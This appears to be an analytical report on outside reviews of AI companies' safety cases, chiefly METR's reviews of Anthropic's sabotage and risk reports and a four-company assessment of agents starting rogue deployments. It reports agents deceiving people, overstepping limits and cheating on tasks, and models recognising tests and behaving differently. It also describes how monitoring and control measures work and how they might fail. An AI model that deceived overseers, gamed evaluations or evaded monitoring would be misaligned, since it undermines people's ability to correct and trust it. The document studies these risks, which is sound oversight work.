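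METR was also not persuaded by exercises in which Anthropic's auditors had found bad behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR thought that behaviour had been too broad and easy to trigger to show whether the auditors would notice something rare or subtle.

All this slightly reduced METR's confidence, but it still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It thought that hidden misalignment of this kind was unlikely in Opus 4, given experience with earlier models, and that the model was not capable enough to do much harm anyway. That reasoning will not apply to much more capable models. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, keep better records of incidents to share with reviewers, and consider removing discussions of AI scheming from its training data.

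The verdict also came late. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May, and Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 by October. The report covers Opus 4.1, a minor update, but not the two newer models, partly because both were more likely to detect that they were being tested.

### Redactions and unverified claims

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions by four tests:

- What kind of material had Anthropic removed, and how much?
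- Did METR agree with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly?
- Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Did any of the hidden material bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small. They covered technical details about how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how one model differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said these details might help people misuse AI or help its competitors, and METR agreed. It thought publishing them would do little for transparency or safety and might do harm. METR also confirmed that the public version marks every redaction where it occurs, which only someone with both versions could check.

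METR found only one group of redactions that mattered to its assessment. These redactions concerned Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 was similar enough to Sonnet 3.7 for experience with the older model to be a useful guide. Part of the evidence was an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. METR asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed. The final report says that such an estimate exists and that reviewers saw it, but does not give the number.

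METR could not independently verify the estimate either, although Anthropic explained part of its method and later shared more about its calculations. The public is therefore relying on METR's opinion of a figure supplied by Anthropic. METR also had to assume that many of the checklist answers were given in good faith, and a company determined to deceive its reviewer could probably have done so.

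Anthropic also had the right to check the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, which METR considered reasonable given the sensitivity of the material. The two sides had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information rather than approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic changed nothing and agreed to link to the review, and METR said the process had not affected its conclusions or tone. An informal understanding offers much less protection when a reviewer wants to publish something damaging, and this review did not test it under those conditions.

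METR assessed the version of the report dated 26 October, and both documents came out two days later.

### Anthropic's internal review

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the internal review, which Anthropic published at the same time. According to Bowman, the team had all the information available to him and his co-authors, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. It objected to some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues say that METR and the internal team both endorsed the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. They largely agreed with the criticism, though not with every point, and thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements.

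The two reviews therefore reached much the same verdict. The internal team had easier access and knew the company far better, yet METR's questions exposed the confusion about training. This is only one case, but it suggests that an outsider may ask for an explanation of something insiders think they already know.

Bowman said that writing the report took about six months and required information from hundreds of people, much of it about who would notice if a model did something strange. The work was useful in itself because it showed, for example, that a file permissions issue nobody had been tracking was important to two or three of the pathways. By the end of November 2025 Anthropic had committed to producing similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier, and METR's *Updates* list four further reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026.

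### A narrower review for OpenAI

Five days before its review of Anthropic's report came out, METR (2025) described a much narrower review it had done for OpenAI. OpenAI was planning to release gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anybody can download and train further. To find out whether a malicious user could train the model to reach the "High" capability thresholds in its safety framework, OpenAI tried to do so itself for biological and chemical threats and for cyberattacks. METR reviewed OpenAI's method but did not assess the model's general abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

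OpenAI asked only for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and would improve either the tests or its attempts to bring out dangerous abilities. It also had to be able to carry them out within 14 working days, using data it could obtain. METR and other reviewers read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

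METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as fully implemented, including five of the urgent ones, and the sixth urgent one as partly addressed. OpenAI adopted most of the advice on bringing out dangerous abilities, but only two of the six recommendations for additional tests.

Two urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in biology protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's three other biology tests, so ProtocolQA could be decisive. METR wanted OpenAI to check that the test was reliable and to train the model on more similar material. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version, because the old one had overestimated their performance, and added protocols with deliberate mistakes to the training data.

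OpenAI also followed METR's advice to explain what resources it assumed an attacker would have. It published results for a version trained only to stop refusing requests, which helps to show whether a model that failed a task was unable or unwilling to do it. METR had also asked for graphs of how biology and cybersecurity scores changed when the model used more computing power to answer, and OpenAI published these for one test.

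OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It replied that it used a "holistic process" that considered test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without this information, a reviewer can still improve the tests but cannot check whether the company drew the right conclusion from the results.

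This review came early enough to change the experiments before OpenAI released the model. METR again worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account for approval. OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. The passage was about how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. METR removed it and said that its conclusions had not changed.

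## The 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic arranged METR's 2025 review for practice, though no rule required it. When the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it included a procedure for outside review of its new risk reports. By early November, METR had published four more reviews of Anthropic's safety documents and a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

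### What the policy requires

The version in force since July 2026 requires a full outside review only for a significantly redacted report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so it largely controls when the requirement begins.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly to research, provided that automated research is a plausible cause and further acceleration is likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows 9-fold. At double the rate it would grow 81-fold,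 because two years of progress would fit into one. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it expects such a rate but has not yet observed it.

Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can demand a review of all or part of a report even if no model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave the trust this power in April, along with the power to approve reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The review can be public or private. According to thezvi, the trust had not requested one by the August report.

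Anthropic says it will "work toward" comprehensive public review of its risk reports. In a full review, it sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust do their own reviews, but does not promise this. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve a report with whatever outside feedback they have by then, so a slow or critical reviewer cannot hold up a decision.

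The policy sets firmer terms for the reviewers. They receive the full text, apart from anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income and reputation. They may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. These terms address a weakness GovAI saw in the risk reports. GovAI thought the reports were valuable for transparency but still depended largely on the company's account of itself.

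### Opus 4.6 and the benefit of hindsight

Anthropic had promised more sabotage reports after the pilot because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached an important research threshold. The first, on Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February. Anthropic argued, as it had for Opus 4, that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible.

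METR published its review on 12 March. Besides the confidential material Anthropic shared, METR (2026) used its own measurements of the model, including the length of software tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, and early results from tests it had not yet released. It therefore relied less on Anthropic's evidence than a reviewer that does no testing would.

METR agreed with the overall rating but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether a model acts against its developer's intentions. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It had raised a similar worry about Opus 4, but this time it could also point to some misaligned behaviour, none of it severe, that the assessment had missed. METR suspected that more such behaviour remained undiscovered.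 It recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply, along with reasoning in which a model disguises its bad intentions.

METR said it would have been less sure of its verdict if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model. It is also weak evidence on whether a model is waiting for a better opportunity.

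Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it, and sent METR the new text on 3 March. METR published separate reviews of the two versions and recommended the review of the original. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic first thought was good enough. This was an improvement on the 2025 exercise, when Anthropic fixed many of the problems before publication and outsiders learned mainly how many there had been.

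### The staff survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, was much more critical. It concerned the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The worry is that a model able to do the work of a large research team could speed up weapons development, or the development of AI itself, enough to threaten international security.

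Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its own employees used the model. METR concluded that the results Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The method still has some appeal, since employees work with the model every day and would probably notice if it could do their jobs.

Some of the survey's problems came from its design. METR thought the sample was too small and wanted more finely graded answers. A coarse question can group an employee who thinks the model can almost do the work with one who thinks it is far from able to. METR also criticised the survey's framing, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A larger sample would not fix poor calibration, because a large group can share the same misjudgement.

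Anthropic's summary also miscounted by treating one person's unanswered question as a negative answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine of ten participants said the model could not replace a researcher and one skipped the question. Reporting that all ten said no would hide the only person who might have disagreed or been unsure. Such an error matters more in a small survey than in a large one.

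METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. AI might substantially speed up AI research while people still did part of the work, which could also be dangerous. Even if employees were right that Opus 4.6 could not replace them, Anthropic could have missed an important part of the risk.

METR agreed with the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this sort of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

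METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion about one model, mostly on grounds that were not Anthropic's. Someone who reads only that METR agreed could easily mistake this for approval of Anthropic's report. The difference matters most for the next model. If Anthropic had asked the same questions about a much more capable system, it might have received similarly reassuring answers, and METR's review gives no reason to trust them. Among METR's own grounds, the lack of public reports is weaker evidence than the tests, because a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

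Anthropic planned to revise the report. METR reviewed the expected changes in a second document and still did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion.

### Two chapters of the August report

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. The chapter behind that rating has eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it already knew about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic thought its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if that last claim were wrong, so the rating depends heavily on it.

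Anthropic supported the claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, its training of the current models, and its alignment assessment. It judged that two of these made such misalignment unlikely and the other two only somewhat unlikely. Four moderate arguments can together make a strong case if they are reasonably independent, but a single problem could weaken several of these. For example, a model that recognises tests might have passed the alignment assessments of earlier generations as well as the current one. Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

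Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarised the outcome as doubts about Anthropic's methodology but agreement that the risk was low. Without interviews or internal data, the reviewers could test the reasoning but had little chance of catching a false description of what Anthropic did, as METR had in 2025 when it asked about training.

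Anthropic also had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions. These terms were more restrictive than Anthropic's own policy, which lets a full reviewer publish anything that is not confidential. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because reviewers know that harsh criticism might not be published. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

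METR did not review the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, a subject for specialists such as SecureBio. That chapter revealed that classifiers were missing from the contractor platforms, which The Next Web considered the most serious disclosure in the report.

The chapter on automated research got much closer attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But it thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then, whereas Anthropic had said they had not.

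Anthropic's public report said that progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The published statement was true, but the public could not tell from the report how close the company was to the threshold, since the statement would have fit a figure of 1.2 equally well. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

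### Eleven weeks of internal data

This review was part of a larger project, which METR described on the same day in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, assessing the company itself more than any document it had written.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the interviews excluded especially sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR got most of what it asked for, but Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

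METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It was very uncertain about this and said the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3. Members of the team still disagreed. The team had thought beforehand a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research normally gets harder as people use up the easy ideas.

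The main evidence METR could publish came from an index Anthropic uses to combine its models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

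METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. People were still running the research and using AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that AI would soon do more of the research alone. It found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

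Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, much as it had the survey in May. People had answered with little effort, and a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

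A 12-fold gain for individuals may be consistent with a doubling of progress for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Because part of that progress comes from more computing power, Cotra supposed that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to around ten because good ideas become harder to find. The estimate rests on a very simple model and does not make the polls reliable.

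The philosopher Toby Ord raised a stronger objection. According to Rodriguez, Ord pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. With that jump accounted for, the scores would show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. METR had tried different statistical methods and left out various benchmarks and models, and nearly every version still gave a figure of around two. It acknowledged other reasons it might have overestimated the change, such as unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 and an index that favours tasks with checkable answers. It might also have underestimated the change, since some growth rates had recently risen further.

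The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check his claim.

### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

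METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used these rights fully, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the evidence it could not discuss had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

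Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

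The safety argument is plausible, though it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest. In 2025 METR saw less and found only one group of redactions that mattered to its assessment. In 2026 it had far more access and reached a more important conclusion, but the public could check much less of it. Anthropic could have partly solved this by letting a second reviewer, unconnected to METR, see the same evidence.

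### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The study also raised the question of whether Anthropic had reached the threshold at which its policy requires outside review. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thought it had. Cotra had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted text. Earlier that week, in the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

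The case that the threshold was crossed is fairly strong. METR's best guess is a doubling, it thinks AI is the main cause, and the policy requires only a plausible link to automated research. However, the published index is 1.9, and its confidence interval extends well below that. The result also depends heavily on the baseline, because an unusually slow baseline period makes any later rate look faster. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so Anthropic could not rely on a figure just below two if it believed its next models would speed up progress further.

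A few days after METR's study, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and declined to say in its system card that the model had triggered the threshold. This does not strictly contradict METR's estimate, which concerned an internal system called Model 4, because Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. But thezvi objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, considering the two models close enough in ability that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold.

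Anthropic's position seems to have changed since its first filing. Rodriguez reported that in its latest filing the company said it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models, and was evaluating the implications. Under the policy, those implications include much stronger security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, and using AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic will also have to get a full outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on such models.

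### Effects and timing

The reviews have most clearly affected the documents. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report during METR's work and planned changes to the February risk report after METR's criticism. In May, METR also asked for better evidence than a staff survey and for attention to acceleration short of full automation. The August report included a statement about the rate of acceleration, although Anthropic may have added it for its own reasons.

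METR's influence on Anthropic's view of its threshold is harder to judge. Before METR published, Anthropic had warned investors that the threshold might soon be crossed, but by then METR had been working with Anthropic's researchers for weeks. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, its position under the policy, and new safety and security measures. There is no sign that any of the four reviews made Anthropic withdraw a model or delay a release.

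None of the reviews came early enough to affect a decision to release a model. The public was already using Opus 4.6 when METR published its March and May reviews, and both reviews of the August report appeared more than two months after Anthropic released the report. By the time METR gave its opinion in November on whether models in use in July had crossed a threshold, Anthropic had finished training two more. METR did test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, according to METR's list of publications, but the test was not a review of Anthropic's case for releasing the model.

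## One assessment of four companies, and how reviewers share their work

METR's reviews of Anthropic usually covered a single document each. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is broader and covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. Developers use agents for much of their own engineering, sometimes with models they have not released.

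METR had announced the plan a few months earlier in its *Progress Report* (2025). It proposed to assess each company regularly and combine the results into a public judgement on whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems.

### How the assessment worked

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works. METR also asked for non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing.

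METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose. METR used those facts, public evidence and its own tests to write the public report, which came out on 19 May.

The companies had no right to approve that report, and METR had told them so. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions after reading their comments. These terms were better than those of METR's gpt-oss-120b review, which needed OpenAI's approval.

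### What METR concluded

METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

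The evidence on motive came largely from incidents, some of which companies had reported to METR privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Part of this evidence came from a METR researcher who had tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

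METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected these findings to become outdated quickly, because it thought more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

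### Why look at four companies together?

A review of a single company cannot show whether a problem is unique to that company. If one developer's agents cheat on hard tasks, its training may be at fault, but if agents from several developers do it, the cause probably lies in methods they share, and fixing one company's training will not solve the problem. Finding no serious incidents also means more across four companies than at one, though only if the companies would have noticed any incidents and told METR.

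Assessing a whole company also suits risks that arise while it is still using a model internally. METR assessed whatever models the companies were running during the same four weeks, whether or not a release was due. It thinks periodic assessments of whole companies are much more promising for misalignment than assessments of single models at release.

Combining the companies may also make disclosure easier, because a developer that would refuse to publish an embarrassing fact under its own name may accept an anonymous version. But readers then cannot see which company has the problem, and a serious failure at one developer could matter a great deal even if the other three were careful.

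### The limits METR admitted

METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". It listed the concessions it had made, most of which could make the companies look safer than they were.

Any company could leave silently any time before it approved the use of its confidential information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst monitoring had left after reading its private report, the public would have seen an assessment of four companies and never known about the fifth. Even if no company left, the option to leave gave each one some leverage, because METR risked losing a company by pressing it too hard.

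Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked these changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where. Without those details, readers may mistake a well-founded warning for speculation. In the 2025 sabotage review, by contrast, METR could confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction in its report.

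METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, so it let companies' borderline redactions stand. Each of these decisions may have been trivial, but they would all have favoured the companies, so their effects would add up.

In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but it biases the assessment if equally weak flattering claims stay in because no company has a reason to complain about them.

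Finally, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though such comparisons are much of the value of examining four developers. A general finding that monitoring varies can let a company with poor monitoring avoid scrutiny, and it gives officials little help in identifying which developer most needs attention.

METR said in its defence that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that these influenced the design of the pilot and many smaller decisions. It still stood by its claims and conclusions, and said that, apart from any exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to those conclusions. It also said that it had received more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluators. It called for clearer standards for disclosure in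 future assessments.

This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt. The biases also weaken one half of the conclusion more than the other. The process tended to soften bad news, yet METR still found that small rogue deployments were plausible, so that finding is fairly credible. The finding that agents could not have made a rogue deployment robust deserves more caution, although it rests partly on METR's own tests. Neither finding is strong evidence about developers outside the pilot.

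### Sharing findings under confidentiality agreements

METR could combine evidence from four companies because it had an agreement with each of them. Separate reviewers cannot pool their evidence as easily. Suppose METR finds a flaw in one company's monitoring while Apollo Research is studying a similar system at another company. If both work under confidentiality agreements, METR needs permission to warn Apollo, and Apollo needs permission to say whether it has seen the same flaw.

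A company can give such permission for a particular review, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it let METR talk to Apollo about an early version of Opus 4. A standing permission would be more useful, since a reviewer may not know in advance whom it will need to consult.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, offers a possible model from biology. It divides information about biological tests into three tiers. Anyone may see the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks may also see full threat models, detailed methods and in-depth analysis. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets normally stay in the most restricted tier. These tiers would help reviewers compare methods, but a second reviewer often most needs to know about specific vulnerabilities.

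Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop at which Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that professional security testers have established rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when. For flaws in AI models, Carlini's own procedure was little more than writing a paper and posting it online. It was unclear whom to tell first, because a flaw in one model can also affect every company that builds products on it.

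Reviewers can avoid some of these problems by working together from the start. In *Canary*, a project run by the American research organisation RAND, METR contributes its experience of testing autonomous AI and RAND its experience of policy research. They plan to share their results with other researchers.

### A standard for evaluators

In 2025 several research groups launched the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent organisations that test AI. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announcement lists speakers from METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, as well as a former acting director of the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The forum released its first standard, AEF-1, at its launch.

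AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally they can examine its internal workings. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore unexpected results. They must also control the evaluation's scope and methods, and how they present the results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard also covers payments that depend on the outcome and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

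SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. Before a model's release, SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the public will get and another without safety filters or safety training, so it can see what the model might do if someone got around the safeguards. It reports which versions it tested and whether its access was adequate. It sometimes charges companies for the cost of an assessment but never accepts money that depends on the result, and it discloses whether it was paid.

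SecureBio's rules on redaction are stricter than those of METR's pilot. A developer may identify confidential business information for removal, but may not hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. METR's staff had contributed to AEF-1 before the pilot, but METR still let companies withhold any non-public information about themselves, which suggests that it is easier to agree on good terms with other evaluators than to get them from four competing companies.

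### A standard for reports

AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work, while STREAM covers what the public can read about a test, whoever ran it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed STREAM with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). The first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities.

STREAM is a checklist that asks whether a report explains which threat a test relates to and what score would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. A report should give the number of questions, how the answers were graded, the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test. It should also compare the model with human experts or explain why not. STREAM also asks how long the company had to interpret the results before release, whether anyone notably disagreed about them, and what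 evidence would have changed the conclusion.

These questions would have exposed OpenAI's failure to share its risk thresholds for gpt-oss-120b. They also reveal changes to familiar tests. For its o3 model, OpenAI made ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who did not know about it could wrongly compare the score with older ones.

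McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company omit details that would help people make weapons from its public report, show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. This would give the reviewer a small, well-defined job that does not require access to the whole company.

A high STREAM score means that a company has explained its test well, but the test itself may still be poor. It is unclear how many developers follow the checklist, though outsiders can apply it without their cooperation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed and two co-authors, 2025) uses it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed had also helped to write STREAM.

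### Advice from OpenAI and from governments

On 29 May 2026 OpenAI published its own advice for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. The playbook concentrates on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. A model that fails a long task with a simple harness may finish it with a good one.

OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to state what they are trying to establish. To find the most a model can do, they should use the strongest setup available to a capable user. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest credible attacker. They should also report their setup and how much computing power they used. In one set of cyberattack tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase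 in the model's budget improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the largest budget tested. Such a result shows the least the model can do, so evaluators should not report it as the maximum.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to check for distorted scores. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers excluded cases where the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5, the model answered correctly even when high scores might have led to restrictions on it. However, in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, which makes the good behaviour less reassuring.

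The advice is mostly sensible, and much of it would make dangerous abilities easier to find. But it comes from a company that these evaluators examine. OpenAI asks them to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding product, and it could use the guidance's list of possible distortions to dismiss an unwelcome result. The guidance also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, the main subject of METR's four-company assessment. OpenAI already applies parts of the guidance, and has given METR and Apollo access to models' reasoning since GPT-5. It hopes that the guidance will inform national and international standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes how the company helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will write criteria for outside assessors.

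In July 2026, governments published a more basic guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The guide offers voluntary advice for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading.

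The network recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they choose a test. They should then divide the questions into separate sets. They can try out ideas on two to five questions, use roughly 70–80% of the total to improve prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final result. Tuning prompts on the questions used for the final result could make the score misleadingly high. Evaluators should also keep full records, compare a sample of automatic grades with human ones, and read transcripts for signs of cheating. The network warns that a model may recognise a test without writing this down, much as METR argued about Opus 4.

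The guide leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and a model's tendency to misbehave, as well as the interpretation of results. It can help a reviewer check one kind of evidence in a safety document, but it does not cover most of the argument in a risk report.

### Shared standards and shared mistakes

If evaluators describe their tests the same way, readers can compare findings, and a second group can build on a result without repeating the test. Developers may also have to answer fewer versions of the same question. Shared software saves further work. METR, for example, has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests. Hawk's intended users include at least one government unit.

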